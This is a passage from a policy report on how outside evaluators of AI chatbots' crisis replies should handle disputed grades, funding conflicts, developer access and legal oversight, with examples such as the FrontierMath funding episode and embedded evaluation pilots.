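| 20 replies wrongly failed | 950 of 1,000 (95.0%) | Pass |
| 22 faulty prompts among the failures | 930 of 978 (95.1%) | Pass |
| 20 wrongly failed and 20 wrongly passed | 930 of 1,000 (93.0%) | Fail |
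| 22 faulty prompts among the failures and 30 among the passes | 900 of 948 (94.9%) | Fail |

The reviewer therefore has to look at some of the 930 passes. How many depends on how far the corrected score exceeds the pass mark. At exactly 950, a single wrongly passed reply would reverse the verdict, so she would have to read them all. If she had accepted 35 of the failed replies, the score would be 965, and 16 wrong passes would bring it below 950. A random sample of about 160 passes with no mistakes would rule out 16 or more wrong passes with 95% confidence. If the sample did contain a mistake, she would need to read more.

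The review can stop early once it is clear that the developer can't overturn the result. If the reviewer reads all 70 failures and would change only six to passes, the chatbot still fails, and the reviewer doesn't need to check the answers originally marked as passes.

### Rules for a confidential review

The evaluator and the developer should agree on the terms before anyone knows the score, including who appoints the reviewer and who pays.

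The review needs a deadline, because without one a developer could use it to delay a warning that parents need. A developer could have two weeks after receiving its score to object, and the reviewer another two weeks to decide. The evaluator would hold back the rating until the deadline, then publish it, with a note if the review was unfinished. The reviewer would work from saved transcripts, so an update to the chatbot during the review would not affect her decision.

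The terms should also limit what the reviewer decides. CTRP's *Proficiency Testing Questions, Complaints, and Appeals Procedure*, from a University of Kentucky programme that checks laboratories' results, allows a laboratory to appeal if it believes the programme made a scoring error. A similar policy for chatbot evaluations would let the reviewer correct a grade that did not follow the scoring rule, but not replace the rule. If she thought the scoring rule was wrong, she could report how many failures depended on it, and the evaluator and its critics could argue about it in public.

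The standard of proof for overturning a grade can by itself decide whether the chatbot passes. Suppose the reviewer would have passed 25 of the 70 failed replies, but considers only eight of the original grades clearly wrong. The chatbot scores 955 and passes if she can overturn any grade she disagrees with, but scores 938 and fails if she can overturn only clear mistakes.

AMTSO's option of demanding proof from the vendor is reasonable when the vendor has the disputed file, but a developer can't prove anything about a prompt it has never seen. It would be fairer to have two reviewers grade the replies independently, and to change a grade only if both disagree with it. The same standard has to apply to passes and failures. The evaluator should mix the failures with the sampled passes and remove the original grades, so that the reviewers can't defer to the graders or tell which replies would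 help the developer.

Reviewers will sometimes need facts that only the developer has. For example, a transcript might show no hotline number because the app displayed it in a separate panel. Without revealing the test message, the reviewers could ask the developer whether the app shows such a panel after a message about self-harm. The developer should also be able to send the reviewers a written argument, which would partly answer White's objection that an outside expert takes the case away from the party it concerns.

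The evaluator should then publish the reviewers' reasons. A useful statement would include how many replies the reviewers read, how many grades they changed in each direction, and how many prompts they struck out and why. If the evaluator published only that the reviewers upheld the rating, a parent couldn't tell a careful review from a hasty one. The evaluator can describe a type of mistake, such as graders overlooking a hotline number at the end of a long reply, without quoting a prompt.

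Prompts that only the reviewers have read can stay in use, as long as the reviewers do not later work for a developer. Once the verdict is final, the evaluator could also show the developer the prompts its model failed, as antivirus laboratories do. The developer could then catch an error like the one in the PSAT question, so the evaluator should still accept corrections for a few weeks.

An evaluator that tested five chatbots twice a year, with each chatbot failing about 70 prompts per test, would have to replace up to 700 prompts a year. The number would be lower if the chatbots failed many of the same prompts. The evaluator should remove the disclosed prompts from every chatbot's next test, because the developer that had seen them would otherwise have an advantage over its rivals.

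## Who pays for the test, who gets access and who rules on a dispute

Outside reviewers can catch a wrong grade, but a developer may also suspect that the evaluator wanted its product to fail. Better methods can only partly remove that suspicion, because an evaluator makes some choices that no method can check.

Suppose chatbot A handles 98% of prompts about substance use correctly and 90% of prompts about depression, while chatbot B does the reverse. The pass mark is 95%. If 70% of the prompts are about substance use, A scores 95.6% and passes, while B scores 92.4% and fails. If 70% are about depression, B passes and A fails. An evaluator could get either result even if it committed to its prompts in advance, drew them at random within each topic and graded every reply correctly. Publishing the mix would let readers see the choice, but they could not calculate which mix is right. They would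 have to decide whether to trust the people who chose it, and knowing who pays those people would help them decide.

### Money from the companies under test

The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropists and from industry, including companies whose products it rates. It says it has complete editorial independence and sole responsibility for its standards. Its parent organisation receives money from OpenAI, yet the institute gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating. That is good evidence of independence in this case, but one harsh rating doesn't show how the institute would treat every funder.

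The institute's method leaves room for judgement because its researchers rate each harm by both how bad its consequences would be and how likely it is. An "infrequent" harm is a high risk if its consequences are "significant" and an unacceptable risk if they are "severe". An evaluator that wanted to please a funder could choose the milder word and so lower the risk rating without changing any grades. Nothing suggests that the institute has done this, and it lists its main severe harms publicly, which makes it harder to do.

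AI companies can also support evaluators without paying them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, says AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that provides it.

Refusing developers' money would not answer every accusation of bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI.

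*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) argues against private tests run by companies that also sell training data. Such a company has a financial reason to rate its customers' models well. Even if it is honest, the same pool of workers may write both the training data and the test questions, so customers' models learn the style of the test without seeing any of it. A defender can answer that a testing company's ratings are worthless once people stop believing them, and that public tests suffer from contamination. Concern for reputation does restrain crude favouritism, but it does much less to prevent the overlap in style, which the company and its customers may not notice.

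### The FrontierMath episode

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with under 2% for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to much of it, including solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either.

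Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and admitted that Epoch should have been more open about the arrangement. No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders could not check, so learning of the arrangement gave them reason to question a score that would otherwise have impressed them.

To remedy this, Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 of some 300 problems. A model trained on the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50. But the comparison can detect only a large advantage, because chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points if a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets.

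In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it solved about 10% of the problems. This was lower than the announced score, but it is weak evidence of cheating because the released model was not the one in the announcement and the two tests used different settings and selections of problems. If Epoch AI had disclosed the funding and access at the start, people could have argued about the score without also wondering what else they had not been told.

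### Paying evaluators differently

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. That rules out the most obvious abuse, paying for a favorable result, but assessors still have an incentive to please a customer who may offer them another contract.

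How much it matters that a developer pays its evaluator depends partly on the evaluator's other income. A developer that pays $200,000 a year to an evaluator with a $400,000 budget could force it to close by leaving, while an evaluator with an $8 million budget could easily replace the same payment. Evaluators should therefore publish each developer's share of their income, along with any free computing or access they receive.

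In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose making disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. They also call for standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. They want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of these researchers work for groups that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in the idea.

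An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would help start. This would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator by withdrawing funding. But if the developers' association also chose the evaluators, it could still drop one that gave harsh ratings. Multi-year grants and a public random draw to assign evaluators to products would reduce that risk.

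### Testing through ordinary accounts

An evaluator that opens ordinary accounts can start without anyone's permission and sees the product as users do. But it may break the developer's terms of use by automating its messages or giving a false age. The developer could close the accounts halfway through the test or threaten to sue. The developer might also recognise the testers from their unusual behaviour.

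Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Testers need both promises because a suspended account can end a five-week test without a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues support such protection if testers follow established good practice, but warn against creating a liability gap that could leave nobody responsible for harm caused by a careless tester.

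Evaluators who test anonymously could register with a trusted third party, since registering with the developer would defeat the purpose of anonymity. The third party would record the evaluator's identity, the accounts and the test dates. If the developer later objected to the accounts, the evaluator could show that it had registered them before the test. The developer would have to promise in advance to respect the register, or be required to by law.

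### Testing with the developer's consent

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a range of access from black-box, where testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, to white-box, where they can inspect everything inside it. An evaluator of crisis replies mostly needs black-box access, plus facts about how the product works. White-box access matters more for finding hidden behaviour that ordinary conversations may not reveal.

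Invited evaluators can also get better protection for their prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared developers' terms in late 2025, relying heavily on the companies' own survey answers:

| Developer | What happens to test prompts | Evaluators' right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | API access without data retention | After company review and possible redaction |
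| OpenAI | No retention on request, where technically feasible | Freely for independent tests of a released model; otherwise after review |
| Google DeepMind | No logging or retention, unless the evaluator agrees to share | Company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI | No logging or retention | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | No logging or retention | Freely once the model is released |

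The comparison had no such terms for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. It also summarises the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose signatories promise not to store or analyse an outside evaluator's prompts and replies without express permission. These promises help evaluators that work with a developer. A consumer group posing as a teenager can't rely on them, but it doesn't need the developer's approval to publish.

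Evaluators who get special access give up some control over their reports. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required evaluators to submit research to the company for written approval before publication. The excerpts defined confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. An evaluator with secret prompts would want such a contract to state that it still owns the prompts and that OpenAI must also keep them confidential.

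A developer's review can reduce the evidence readers see in a report without changing the report's conclusions. After OpenAI reviewed METR's assessment of its open-weight models, METR (2025) kept its conclusions but removed a comparison between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft that OpenAI considered confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to one of METR's recommendations.

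In 2026 developers began to let evaluators work inside their companies. Tlaie and Farrell had earlier described on-site evaluation as the preferred format, but not feasible at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access four organisations received in November. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

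One of the four, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access from early December, and the lab accepts no payment beyond computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

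Transluce can, however, report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, under which a team of six spending four months at OpenAI could publicly explain the limits on its work. Readers can allow for a gap in an evaluation only if they know about it, so all evaluators should insist on this right before signing an agreement.

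Even government evaluators can lack the access they need. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not run the tests needed to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also points out that companies have no obligation to listen to their evaluators.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins says the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audits become compulsory a year later. A developer that breaks the law for the first time risks a penalty of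 as much as $1 million, which the state's attorney general can seek in court, and the maximum triples for repeat violations.

The audits will do little to resolve a dispute like the one over ChatGPT for Teens. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether a company follows its own published plan for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons that could kill many people. A missing hotline number is not such a risk. The developer also hires the auditor, which raises the payment problem again, although the law has rules on auditor independence.

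California and New York have safety laws for AI developers, but neither state requires an equivalent audit. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but negotiators later removed it. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system.

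The European Union relies more on its own regulator. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate very large-scale risks, and it can appoint independent experts to help. The Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers over these models to begin on August 2, 2026. The Act mentions access through APIs and other technical means, including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules from this spring specify that this includes model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees.

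A provider has a right to be heard before the Commission takes a measure against it, and normally has at least ten working days to respond. This protects the provider against the Commission's mistakes, but the provider cannot use it to make a private evaluator correct a rating, because the Commission's case concerns the model, not the evaluator's test of it.

### Who could settle the argument

Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot disputes 20 of its 70 recorded failures, and the evaluator refuses to change them. Several kinds of referee could rule on the dispute. The speeds below are rough judgements.

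| Referee | Independence | Speed | Protection for secret prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers chosen by contract | Good if neither side controls their appointment or pay | Weeks | Strong, since few people read them |
| Accredited body | Good if another body can withdraw its accreditation | Weeks to months | Strong if its rules cover evaluators' secrets |
| Court | Strong | Months to years | Weaker, since the other side can demand evidence |
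| Regulator | Usually strong, but open to political pressure | Months | Good if it limits who sees them |

**Reviewers chosen by contract** suit a dispute about grades best, because they can read the conversations within a few weeks. The weak point is how they are appointed. In Transluce's pilot, a disagreement over access or redactions goes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee oversees the company independently of management, but it still belongs to one side in the dispute. Under a fairer contract, each side could strike names from a list of clinicians, and the reviewers would be drawn at random from the rest. Each side could pay half the cost in advance, so that neither could withhold the fee after a decision it disliked.

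A consumer group can't negotiate a contract with a developer before an anonymous test without revealing that it plans one. It could instead publish a standing offer that lets any developer with a bad rating have the disputed grades reviewed under the same terms, and commits the group to accepting the result. The developer would sign only after the test, and a small developer could have its share of the fee waived.

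**Accreditation** would save people from having to judge each evaluator's honesty. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and auditors could lose their accreditation. Companies would have a structured way to correct factual errors but could not influence the conclusions. The proposal covers the encouragement of self-harm as well as cyberattacks and weapons, so unlike the Illinois law, it could apply to a test of replies to people in crisis.

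They also propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much an auditor had taken on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception. The two highest levels are not yet technically feasible. A consumer test fits awkwardly on this scale because the tester relies little on the company's word but sees nothing inside the company.

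An accredited body would need agreed standards before it could say that an evaluator had broken one. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that a lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. It advises outsiders who repeat a developer's tests to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A body with little money could apply the same advice to evaluators' ratings, rechecking any score within two points of the pass mark and leaving clear passes and failures alone unless someone produced evidence of a mistake.

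A court can compel evidence from both sides, which matters when the answer is in a developer's logs. But it is poorly suited to a dispute over 20 grades. The lawsuit between CrowdStrike and NSS Labs took 27 months to produce a correction, and most chatbots would change many times in that period. Judges also decide legal questions, such as whether a tester acted recklessly, and may not settle whether the score was accurate.

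**A regulator** is most useful when it runs its own test. The American car-safety agency exposed the mistake in Consumer Reports' child-seat tests by checking the magazine's data and retesting the same models. A regulator could write 1,000 new crisis prompts to the evaluator's published design and send them to the chatbot through ordinary accounts. The evaluator would not have to show anyone its prompts. If the regulator's score were close to the evaluator's 93%, the developer would have a hard time blaming the evaluator's funders. If it were 97%, the evaluator would have to explain the difference, first checking whether the chatbot had been updated between the two tests.
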